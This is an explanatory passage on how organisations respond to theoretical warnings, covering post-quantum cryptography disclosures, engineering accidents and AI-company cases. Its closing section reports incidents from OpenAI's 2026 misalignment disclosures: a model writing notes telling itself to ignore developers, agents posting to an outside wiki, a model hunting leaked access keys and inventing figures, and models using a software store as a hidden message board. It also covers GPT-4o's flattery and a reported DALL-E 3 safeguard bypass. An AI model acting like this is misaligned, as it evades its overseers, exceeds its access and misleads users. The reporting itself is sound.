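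Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years, needs seven years to migrate, and expects the threat in 20 years. It has to start migrating within three years (20 − 10 − 7 = 3). If new research cuts the estimate to 12 years, the hospital should have started five years ago. Even if it starts today, an attacker will be able to read records sent between years 2 and 7 before their 10 years of secrecy end.

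Nobody knows z, so an organisation has to weigh probabilities. If migrating early costs an extra $1 million and exposure would cost $50 million, an organisation should start early when doing so lowers the chance of exposure by more than two percentage points, even if it thinks a quantum computer is unlikely. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), rejects the excuse that such machines "may never turn up," according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

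The best argument against hurrying is that new algorithms have been tested less. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's selection process, in about an hour on one processor core. An organisation that had relied on SIKE alone would have been worse off than if it had kept RSA. Many systems therefore combine an old algorithm with a new one, so an attacker must break both.

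### A warning with a price attached

In November 2026 Anthropic found a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind the new standards. It shared the work on 16 November with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, and published it two weeks later. The attack requires a quantum computer and concerns structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on these lattices.

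CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack is not an emergency. For a lattice of size n, the number of operations the attack needs grows roughly as n^(c·log n), for some constant c, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards use n = 256, and at that size the attack needs far more than 2^1000 operations, vastly more than older attacks need.

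An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/2) operations and a new one takes n^(20·log n), with logarithms to base 2. At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^128 operations and the new one takes 2^1280. The new attack takes fewer operations only when n is above about 6,400.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the migration, using the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm quickly. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the NCSC told organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

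With a work estimate, experts could take the result seriously without telling everyone to stop using the standards. They could also learn from Anthropic's report that it had not improved attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice systems. CIRG asked AI labs to publish what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

### The statement of 5 December 2026

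The next warning was a joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI on 5 December, which included no work estimate. The companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies brought the migration of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

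The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already responded on 2 December. In a press release quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, it told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography and called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat." The same day, NSA officials joined CISA and the White House cyber office in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat." The two messages are compatible if an attack still requires large resources but secrets must be kept for decades, though many readers found them contradictory.

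The NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse called it "new" and "valid" and said he didn't expect criminals to be able to use it. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. But according to Martin, Whitehouse stressed that such deadlines "aren't optional."

Outsiders could not check any of this. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government would say which standards were affected or whether the attacks break or only weaken them. Whitehouse's confirmation adds some support, but he didn't explain how the NCSC had checked the discovery.

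Experts therefore tried to work out the answer from the NSA's guidance. The NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved algorithms but allowed larger RSA keys as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are common on the web and in cryptocurrencies, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*) was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the larger keys. Hurst added that knowing what to do didn't require settling the question.

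That is true of the long-term decision to migrate, but not of the order of migration. A bank that uses elliptic curves in one system and RSA in another would like to know which to replace first. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed but could only advise people to assume that both were affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin's price plunged during the week.

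The companies had a reason not to name the algorithm. Other researchers would then know where to look, and nobody can replace the algorithm everywhere within weeks. If the companies had a practical attack, they could prove it without revealing the method by publishing the solution to a public challenge problem. But the solution would still identify the algorithm, and they couldn't produce one if the attack still took too much computation to run.

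Some institutions acted without the details. *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by 4 December NIST was considering retiring older algorithms faster, and Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use one common 256-bit curve. Former government experts told Johnson that these moves might be preparation for future uncertainty rather than a response to a serious break.

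The latest dispute is about who may continue the research. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already halted the labs' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for future work. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, because the NSA also breaks codes.

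### What AI safety lacks

Cryptographers could act on these warnings because they had a shared measure of the resources an attack would require, bodies that could retire an algorithm, and algorithms to replace it. AI safety has each of these only in part.

SHA-1 was designed to require about 2^80 attempts to find a collision, so a method that needed 2^69 counted as a break even though nobody could run it. AI developers set no comparable standard for jailbreaks. They publish success rates, which depend on the prompts the testers chose and how hard they tried. A developer could instead state that defeating a safeguard should take a skilled team at least 500 hours. A researcher could then argue that a new method would need only 50, and the developer could test part of the method. Hours are a cruder measure than hash attempts, because people differ in skill and AI tools keep making people faster.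 Measuring hours also doesn't work for hazards, such as the chatbot that confuses doses.

NIST can forbid federal agencies to use an algorithm because of a calculation, but no standards body can make every AI company abandon a training method for that reason. Still, unless a model is open-weight, customers use it on the company's servers, so the company can withdraw it much faster than the web gave up SHA-1.

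The lack of replacements is the hardest problem. A website that switched from SHA-1 to SHA-2 lost almost nothing, but no available language model can read strangers' messages and reliably resist prompt injection. A company that believes a theoretical report about its email assistant has to restrict what the assistant can do or accept the risk. NIST began looking for post-quantum algorithms eight years before it had any to offer, and AI companies could likewise pay for work on safer designs before anyone demonstrates that current ones fail.

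## Engineers' warnings before accidents

Engineers also predict failures that nobody has yet seen, but they usually have to report them to the organisation that would pay for the repair or the delay. The five warnings in the table range from one question in an email to laboratory tests. Each came before a major accident, and each organisation failed to act for a different reason.

| Accident | Warning | Evidence level | Response | Time until the accident |
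|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Operators may cut off emergency cooling too early | 4 for the mistake, 2 for the damage | The warning got lost between offices | 13 months |
| Challenger, 1986 | Rubber seals may fail in the cold | 3, plus damage on earlier flights | Managers wanted proof of danger | 6 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | A tsunami could reach 15.7 metres | 2 | Executives asked for more study | 33 months |
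| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | One bad sensor could mislead the flight software | 1 | Boeing assumed that pilots would cope | 34 months |
| Titan, 2023 | The hull may be unsafe at depth | 1, plus defects in other parts | The company fired the engineer and sued him | 65 months |

### Three Mile Island

In the type of reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, water under high pressure cools the fuel. Operators judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. This works unless a valve at the top of the tank sticks open. Steam then escapes, the pressure falls, and water elsewhere in the circuit boils and pushes more water up into the tank. The gauge shows a high level while the fuel is losing its water. An operator who trusts the gauge will turn down the emergency pumps, which makes the leak far more dangerous.

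In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, shut off the emergency cooling pumps too early. The reactor suffered no serious damage because it was running at only 9% power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote to colleagues in February 1978 that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the fuel would have been uncovered. His warning described a mistake that operators had already made, and was theoretical only in assuming full power. He wanted the company to tell operators to keep the pumps running until the water was safely below its boiling point.

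Carl Michelson was an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company that had ordered reactors from Babcock & Wilcox. He found the same danger by calculating what would happen during a very small leak, and concluded that the level in the tank was a poor guide to the amount of water over the fuel. His analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its advisory committee on reactor safety. In January 1978, an NRC official also pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake.

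The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed any of these warnings to the plants. At Babcock & Wilcox, Dunn's advice went to the customer service department, where staff worried that operators who followed it might fill the whole system with water and damage it. In August 1978 a manager, Donald Hallman, asked another department to resolve this concern, but he had received no written answer when the accident happened seven months later.

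On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the core was badly damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the flow alone. It estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could restart the reactor, but the reactor never ran again.

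Nobody at Babcock & Wilcox had decided that Dunn was wrong. His colleagues had raised a reasonable objection, and further analysis could have answered it, but no one person was responsible for getting that answer. Dunn also had no equivalent of the 90-day deadline that outside security researchers set. (The NRC now has a generic issues programme to keep track of problems that affect many plants.)

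### The Challenger seals

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so hot gas could escape through a joint before the rings closed the gap. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, inspected the hardware from a cold launch in January 1985 and saw that a large amount of gas had blown past a seal. Thiokol then tested how quickly a compressed ring recovered. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

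In a memo of 31 July 1985, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the company could lose a flight and its crew. According to his account at the Online Ethics Center, an attempt to form a team to work on the seals had "virtually failed" on 19 July, and the memo got an official team started in August. But his boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE," and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to investigators after the accident. His colleague A. R. Thompson proposed a larger ring and thicker shims (spacers that squeeze the ring harder) in another memo in the Center's collection. Thompson called these simple ways to reduce the risk in the meantime, since some of the permanent solutions would take several years.

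On 27 January 1986, the forecast low for the night before the Challenger launch was 18°F. Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting* describes how Thiokol's engineers spent the day persuading their managers to oppose any launch below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. Thiokol gave NASA that recommendation in the evening. NASA's managers answered that the data were inconclusive because gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers withdrew their objection.

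Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when a contractor normally had to prove that it was safe. The evidence was too weak to prove either, so Challenger launched when the normal rule would have kept it on the ground.

The engineers could have made a stronger case with data they already had. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights and found seal damage on seven. All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the seven damaged flights included the four coldest would be about 1 in 250. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the comparison was chosen after the data were known. Thiokol's charts that evening left out the flights without damage, which made the pattern hard to see.

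A seal failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about the recommendation against launching below 53°F or the engineers' continuing opposition. It concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Formal dissent procedures let engineers take their concerns directly to the people who make the final decision.

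### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

In 2002 a Japanese government research body concluded that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan, including the stretch near the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where none was on record. In 2008, engineers working for the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that such a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. TEPCO's official estimate was 5.7 metres, and the main buildings stood 10 metres above the reference sea level.

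In June 2008, the engineers reported the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in TEPCO's nuclear division. He approved a plan to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its guidelines for calculating tsunamis, and TEPCO took no specific measures to protect the plant in the meantime.

There were reasons to doubt the 15.7-metre estimate. The calculation used an earthquake from another part of the coast, and the society's 2002 guidelines, which the government accepted, did not assume a similar one near Fukushima. TEPCO also surveyed for sediment left by a great ninth-century tsunami and, according to its 2011 timeline (TEPCO (2011)), found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture.

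More study was therefore a reasonable response, but TEPCO did not combine it with temporary protection. On 7 March 2011 it showed the estimate to the nuclear regulator in a 30-to-40-minute meeting. The tsunami came four days later. TEPCO's *Results of the investigation regarding tsunami* (2011) reports that the water reached an elevation of 14 to 15 metres in most of the main building area and was four to five metres deep there. The flooding knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

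A faster decision might not have produced a sea wall in time. TEPCO had estimated that one would take about four years, and the tsunami came less than three years after Muto saw the figures. Watertight doors and a backup power supply on higher ground would have taken less time.

A modest precaution helped protect another plant on the same coast. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) compares five plants affected by the earthquake and tsunami, including Tokai Daini. Its owner had raised the wall around the seawater pumps to 6.1 metres after the local government published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The water there reached about 5.4 metres. It got through an unfinished part of the wall and disabled one pump, but the others kept working and the operators cooled the reactor safely.

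Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive in March 2025, after lower courts found that the two men could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty. A criminal conviction requires much stronger evidence than a decision to install watertight doors. TEPCO could have judged a 15.7-metre tsunami improbable and still paid for the cheaper protections.

TEPCO sent the question back to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose method the new estimate had cast doubt on. It set no date by which it had to act if the answer was still uncertain. The society later acknowledged that its engineers and researchers had been unable to estimate the scale of the disaster.

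### Boeing's single sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. It relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS made the plane vulnerable if one sensor failed. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the investigation in the US House of Representatives, quoted the email in a letter to their colleagues. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* adds that the engineer was an "authorized representative," a Boeing employee who represented the Federal Aviation Administration when the company checked its designs.

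The plane was vulnerable, but Boeing considered the risk acceptable because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. Federal guidelines allowed designers to assume a response within four seconds, but Boeing already had evidence that pilots could take longer. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a November 2012 email about a simulator session in which Boeing's own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond. According to DeFazio and Larsen, Boeing knew that such a delay could be "catastrophic."

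Boeing had not tested the assumption under realistic conditions either. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Most airline pilots didn't know MCAS existed. The House Transportation Committee (2020) called Boeing's assumptions about the system "fundamentally faulty."

In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing then changed the software to compare the two sensors.

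The email contained a question and no prediction of a crash, so it would have been a weak report under most of the rules in earlier sections. It was still useful because a correct answer would have included the assumption about pilots, which Boeing could have tested in a simulator. The FAA couldn't easily check the answer itself. Courthouse News reports that Boeing withheld the data on slow responses, which it had no duty to share, and that the House investigators recommended requiring disclosure.

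### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, a company in Washington state, built the submersible Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its hull was made of carbon fibre, an unusual material for a crewed vessel at that depth. David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, inspected the vessel and on 18 January 2018 gave his managers a list of 26 components that needed attention. He also wanted the hull tested further before anyone dived in it. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), he argued for these tests the next day in a two-hour meeting with Stockton Rush, the chief executive. OceanGate fired him four days later.

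Lochridge's list described defects he had seen, but his warning about the hull was still theoretical because he had no test showing that it would fail. An uncrewed pressure test could have supplied the evidence, and other submersible makers routinely ran such tests, but only OceanGate could order one on its hull. A company that insists on proof and also controls the test can keep a warning theoretical indefinitely.

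In February 2018 Lochridge complained to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under a law that protects seamen from retaliation for reporting dangers. The OSHA investigator emailed a Coast Guard officer about the case on 26 February, but a forensic search after the accident established that the officer never received the message. In June OceanGate sued Lochridge, accusing him among other things of giving OSHA confidential information. The investigator considered the lawsuit a "big red flag" but had a large backlog, and OSHA never started the investigation. In December Lochridge withdrew his complaint. He said that the legal battle had taken an emotional toll and that he and his wife wanted it to be over.

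The US Coast Guard called this a missed opportunity, since early intervention might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or give up its plans. At a 2024 hearing, Lochridge testified that an investigation of his concerns might have prevented the deaths (Taipei Times, 2024). But OSHA's case was about whether OceanGate had punished him illegally. The Coast Guard was the agency that could have examined whether the vessel was safe, and Lochridge had not contacted it himself.

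The hull that imploded was also built after his inspection. In May 2019 a pilot found a crack about four feet long in the hull he had inspected, and OceanGate eventually retired it after further tests. The company told neither its customers nor the authorities about the crack. It then built a second carbon-fibre hull, which imploded on 18 June 2023 on the vessel's 88th dive, killing Rush and the four others on board.

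People inside the second hull heard a loud bang at the end of dive 80, in July 2022. Ladkin (2025), in *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss*, notes that the NTSB saw clear signs of delamination, meaning that the layers of carbon fibre were separating. The Coast Guard found that the hull's sensors had recorded a change after that dive, but OceanGate plotted the data in a way that hid it. The director of engineering left in early 2023, and nobody held the post during that year's Titanic expedition. An earlier director had refused to approve a Titanic expedition, and OceanGate fired him soon after the first hull cracked. A contractor who raised concerns in 2022 was told she had a "bad attitude" and sent home early. By retaliating against Lochridge, the company therefore lost other people's warnings as well as his advice, because they learned to keep quiet.

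OSHA now sends such complaints to a shared Coast Guard mailbox that staff monitor full time, so a report no longer depends on one officer checking email. The Coast Guard's investigators also recommended a formal agreement between the agencies on who should act when a retaliation complaint contains a safety warning.

### Experiments on the deaf effect

Researchers use the term "deaf effect" for cases where a decision-maker hears bad news about a project and continues it anyway. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played a manager who learns that a software project is in trouble and must decide whether to continue. Participants who found the person reporting the problem more credible considered the message more relevant and the project riskier, and were less willing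 to continue.

*Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) found that decision-makers were more likely to ignore a messenger they saw as an opponent than one they saw as a partner. This is a problem for theoretical reports, since readers can't test an argument by running it and may rely more on their opinion of its author. A company could reduce the effect by having somebody assess the argument before learning who sent it.

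Participants in such experiments read about an invented project and lose nothing if it fails. Rush had his own money and reputation at stake, and stakes like these could make a real manager listen more carefully or resist more strongly. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the messenger affects how managers receive a warning than of how often they ignore good warnings.

### Evidence from company hotlines

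Many companies give employees a hotline for reporting misconduct or danger. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested these hotlines by contacting nearly 250 companies with inquiries about four kinds of alleged misconduct. About a fifth had some obstacle that made reporting difficult. An employee who meets such an obstacle may give up, leaving the company with no record that anyone tried to warn it.

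Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports from a company that runs hotlines for other firms. Companies whose employees used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. In a 2018 summary of the research, they reported that companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that ranks above five-sixths of the others.

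The result contradicts the idea that many reports signal a badly run company. It doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because treating staff well may both increase reports and reduce lawsuits. Most hotline reports are about personnel matters and other misconduct, and few resemble Michelson's calculation.

Stubben and Welch also found that managers confirmed secondhand reports, from people who had not witnessed the problem, about 48% more often than firsthand ones. This may be because people report their own grievances even when these are minor, but pass on someone else's only when it seems serious. A company that closed every secondhand report for lack of direct evidence would lose many that it could have confirmed.

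### Hindsight and warnings that did not come true

All five engineering cases come from investigations of accidents. Investigators search the files for anyone who predicted the accident, and in a large organisation they often find someone. Nobody searches as hard for memos warning of accidents that never happened. The cases therefore show that warnings often come before accidents, but they don't show what fraction of warnings were followed by one.

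Readers of an accident report know how the decision turned out, and that knowledge also changes how people judge it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and about a quarter said yes. They told a second group that the flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent to go without the precaution. More than half said it had.

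Some reporting systems count every report they receive, so the share that is confirmed can be calculated. The NRC's yearly figures show that it usually substantiates a minority of the safety allegations it gets from workers and the public. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for thousands of organisations, found that the median organisation substantiated 45% of its reports in 2023. At curl, the free software project with the overloaded security team, the confirmed share has ranged from under 5% to about 16%. Most allegations to the NRC and to hotlines concern something that has already happened, such as a skipped inspection, so an investigator can look for records and witnesses. Predictions are harder to substantiate, so the share confirmed is probably lower.

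Even when the rate is low, examining the warnings can be worth the cost. Suppose a reactor operator receives 200 serious warnings a year for ten years and spends $20,000 examining each one, for a total of $40 million. If an accident during that time would cost $1 billion, close to the lowest estimate for Three Mile Island, the examinations would need more than a 4% chance of preventing it to justify their cost.

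Acting on the warnings is much more expensive. If the operator accepts one warning in 20 and spends $5 million on each repair, the repairs add $500 million, and the programme needs a 54% chance of preventing the accident to justify its cost. False alarms therefore matter more when the response is expensive. Dunn proposed an instruction to operators, which would have cost almost nothing, and Boisjoly proposed waiting for warmer weather, but TEPCO's sea wall would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

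The outcome is also a poor test of whether a warning deserved action. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used the data available before the Challenger launch to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at about 13% at 31°F, the expected launch temperature, and about 2% at 60°F. By that estimate, the joints would have held in about seven out of eight such launches. Had they held, NASA might have counted Boisjoly's warning as a false alarm, even though a 13% chance of killing the crew was a strong reason to wait.

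It is fairer to judge a response by whether it made sense given the evidence available at the time. TEPCO's request for more study was at least partly reasonable, since experts did disagree about the earthquake. Babcock & Wilcox's failure to answer Hallman and OceanGate's decision to fire Lochridge instead of testing the hull would have been mistakes even if no accident had followed.

### The Citicorp Center repair

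In 1978 the engineer William LeMessurier acted on a theoretical warning about a tower whose structure he had designed. The tower, Citicorp Center in New York, has 59 storeys and stands on tall columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. After an engineering student asked him a question, LeMessurier calculated the effect of winds that hit the tower's corners and found that they increased the force in some of the diagonal braces by 40%.

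LeMessurier calculated that a 40% increase in the wind's pull on the braces would increase the load on their bolted joints by 160%. Wind pulls a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, so the bolts carry only the difference. For example, if the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the wind's pull rises to 140, they carry 65, which is 160% more. The original design had called for strong welds, but the builders had used bolts to save money.

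He took the problem to Alan Davenport, a wind expert who had tested a model of the tower in a wind tunnel, and used the results to estimate how strong a storm would break the weakest joint. New York could expect such a storm about once in 16 years if a power failure stopped the tower's damper, a heavy block on the top floors that reduced swaying. With the damper working, it could expect one about once in 55 years. Over ten years, the chance of a strong enough storm was therefore 48% without the damper and 17% with it.

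LeMessurier told Citicorp, and within days its executives agreed to repairs. From August to October 1978, welders worked at night to fasten steel plates over more than 200 joints. A hurricane approached in early September, when the work was only partly done, but it veered out to sea.

Several things made this warning easier to act on than the others. LeMessurier had designed the building, so it was hard to dismiss him as an outsider who didn't understand it. He had a specific fault, a probability and a repair that would take weeks. The hurricane season also gave Citicorp a deadline. He risked his career and a lawsuit, but the people he told did not punish him, and Citicorp settled for the $2 million his insurance would pay.

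However, Citicorp and the engineers kept the danger from the people who worked and lived nearby, which was a serious flaw in the response. The public learned of it only in 1995, from an article in *The New Yorker*. City officials had drawn up evacuation plans, but the neighbours could not decide for themselves whether to stay away during a storm.

The warning may also have been wrong, though after the repair no storm could test it. In 2019 researchers at NIST recalculated the wind forces with modern methods and found that winds hitting the corners put less demand on the structure than winds hitting the faces, which the original design had allowed for. They suggested that engineers reassess whether the tower had been as vulnerable as LeMessurier believed.

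## Warnings from AI company staff and outside evaluators

Employees of an AI company can often see signs of a flaw before customers or regulators do, because they test the system and read its internal records. But they depend on the company for their jobs, and confidentiality agreements limit whom they can tell. Outside evaluators are freer to criticise, but they see only what the company shows them.

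### Robbie Miller's email at Uber

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that tested Uber's self-driving cars, emailed executives and lawyers to say that the cars were having too many accidents. He wrote that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February and were hitting something every 15,000 miles. He blamed the software and the backup drivers, some of whom he thought Uber had not properly vetted or trained. He proposed cutting the fleet by 85%. Five days after the email, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Information, a technology news site, published parts of the email that December.

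Miller had level 4 evidence of minor accidents but still had to infer the danger of a fatal one. Uber's cars hadn't driven far enough for their record of deaths to show how great that danger was. By the end of 2017 they had driven about 2 million miles without killing anyone, while US roads as a whole have roughly one death per 85 million miles. A fleet 50 times as dangerous as ordinary traffic would still have had a 31% chance of driving that far without a death. Minor accidents were more informative because there were enough of them to count.

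When the email became public, Uber replied that its team was focused on returning to the road safely and would resume testing only after making key improvements. The NTSB later counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit Uber's car, so Miller's figures may have made the software look worse than it was.

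The NTSB also found the weaknesses that Miller had described. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator was looking at her phone. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn and had no safety division or formal safety plan. Five days was too short to repair the software, but Uber could have parked most of the cars in a day.

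### Shane Jones and DALL-E 3

In December 2023 Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, reported a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3, but deleted the letter, saying Microsoft's lawyers had demanded that he do so. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general.

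The companies disputed Jones's finding. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received his report on 1 December and that his technique did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft said the same about its own image products. It added that it had recommended that Jones use its internal channels so it could test his concerns before he made them public. Outsiders could not tell who was right without the prompts and the test results.

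In March 2024 Jones told Microsoft's board and the US Federal Trade Commission that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image tool, produced violent and sexual pictures in response to ordinary requests. A request about abortion rights could produce images of demons, and one about a car accident could produce images of women in underwear. This complaint was easier to check than his previous one, and the broadcaster CNBC recreated such images itself. Within days Microsoft had blocked some of the search terms, but CNBC found that "car accident" still produced bloody scenes.

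By then, one of Microsoft's own employees had been warning the company for three months. Independent reproduction and national publicity helped the March complaint, and it's hard to know which mattered more.

### The testers of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In a post on 2 May it disclosed that some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The post paraphrases the testers' doubts.

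The testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and had not identified the problem as flattery. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good scores on its standard tests and an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but the company had no test for it. OpenAI chose to release the update and later said this was "the wrong call."

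The A/B test was poor evidence because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the training signals that kept flattery in check. The test therefore measured much the same user approval that the training had rewarded.

An invented example shows how OpenAI could have weighed the two kinds of evidence. Suppose that one update in ten is harmfully flattering. A flattering update passes the A/B test 80% of the time and a good one 60% of the time. Testers object to half of the flattering updates and a tenth of the good ones, and their objections don't depend on the A/B result. The odds that an update is flattering start at 1 to 9. Passing the A/B test multiplies them by 80/60, and an objection from the testers multiplies them by 50/10:

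(1/9) × (80/60) × (50/10) ≈ 0.74.

Odds of 0.74 mean a probability of about 43%. The favourable test makes flattery slightly more likely, and the vague complaint makes it much more likely. OpenAI could have used real figures only if it had a record of how often testers' complaints had been right.

With little effort, the testers could also have collected 20 conversations in which the old and new versions differed, and OpenAI could have asked people who didn't know which was which to say what was wrong. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch because of impressions like the testers', even when the A/B tests look good.

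### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

By 2026 OpenAI also had to decide when to tell the public that its models had misbehaved. On 4 September outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 17,000 posts they had found on DSEwiki, a German software wiki with about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define when and how it would share such incidents.

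OpenAI announced its rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that misalignment means a model's goals or actions diverge from what people intend. In one report, an unreleased model wrote summaries for its own later use that included instructions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model searched GitHub for other people's leaked access keys, failed to get the financial data it was seeking, and invented the figures. In a third case, models in supposedly separate training exercises used an internal software store as a message board.

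According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and choose one of three tracks.

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, usually for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

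OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal or disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee who wants an incident published but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The company says it favours openness even when it isn't sure how much an incident matters.

The targets are much faster than OpenAI's earlier practice. The public learned of the oldest of the six incidents, from October 2025, about 11 months after it happened. But OpenAI's staff choose the track, and an appeal goes only to OpenAI's leaders. The company told Fried and Sabin that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, which suggests that much still depends on judgement.

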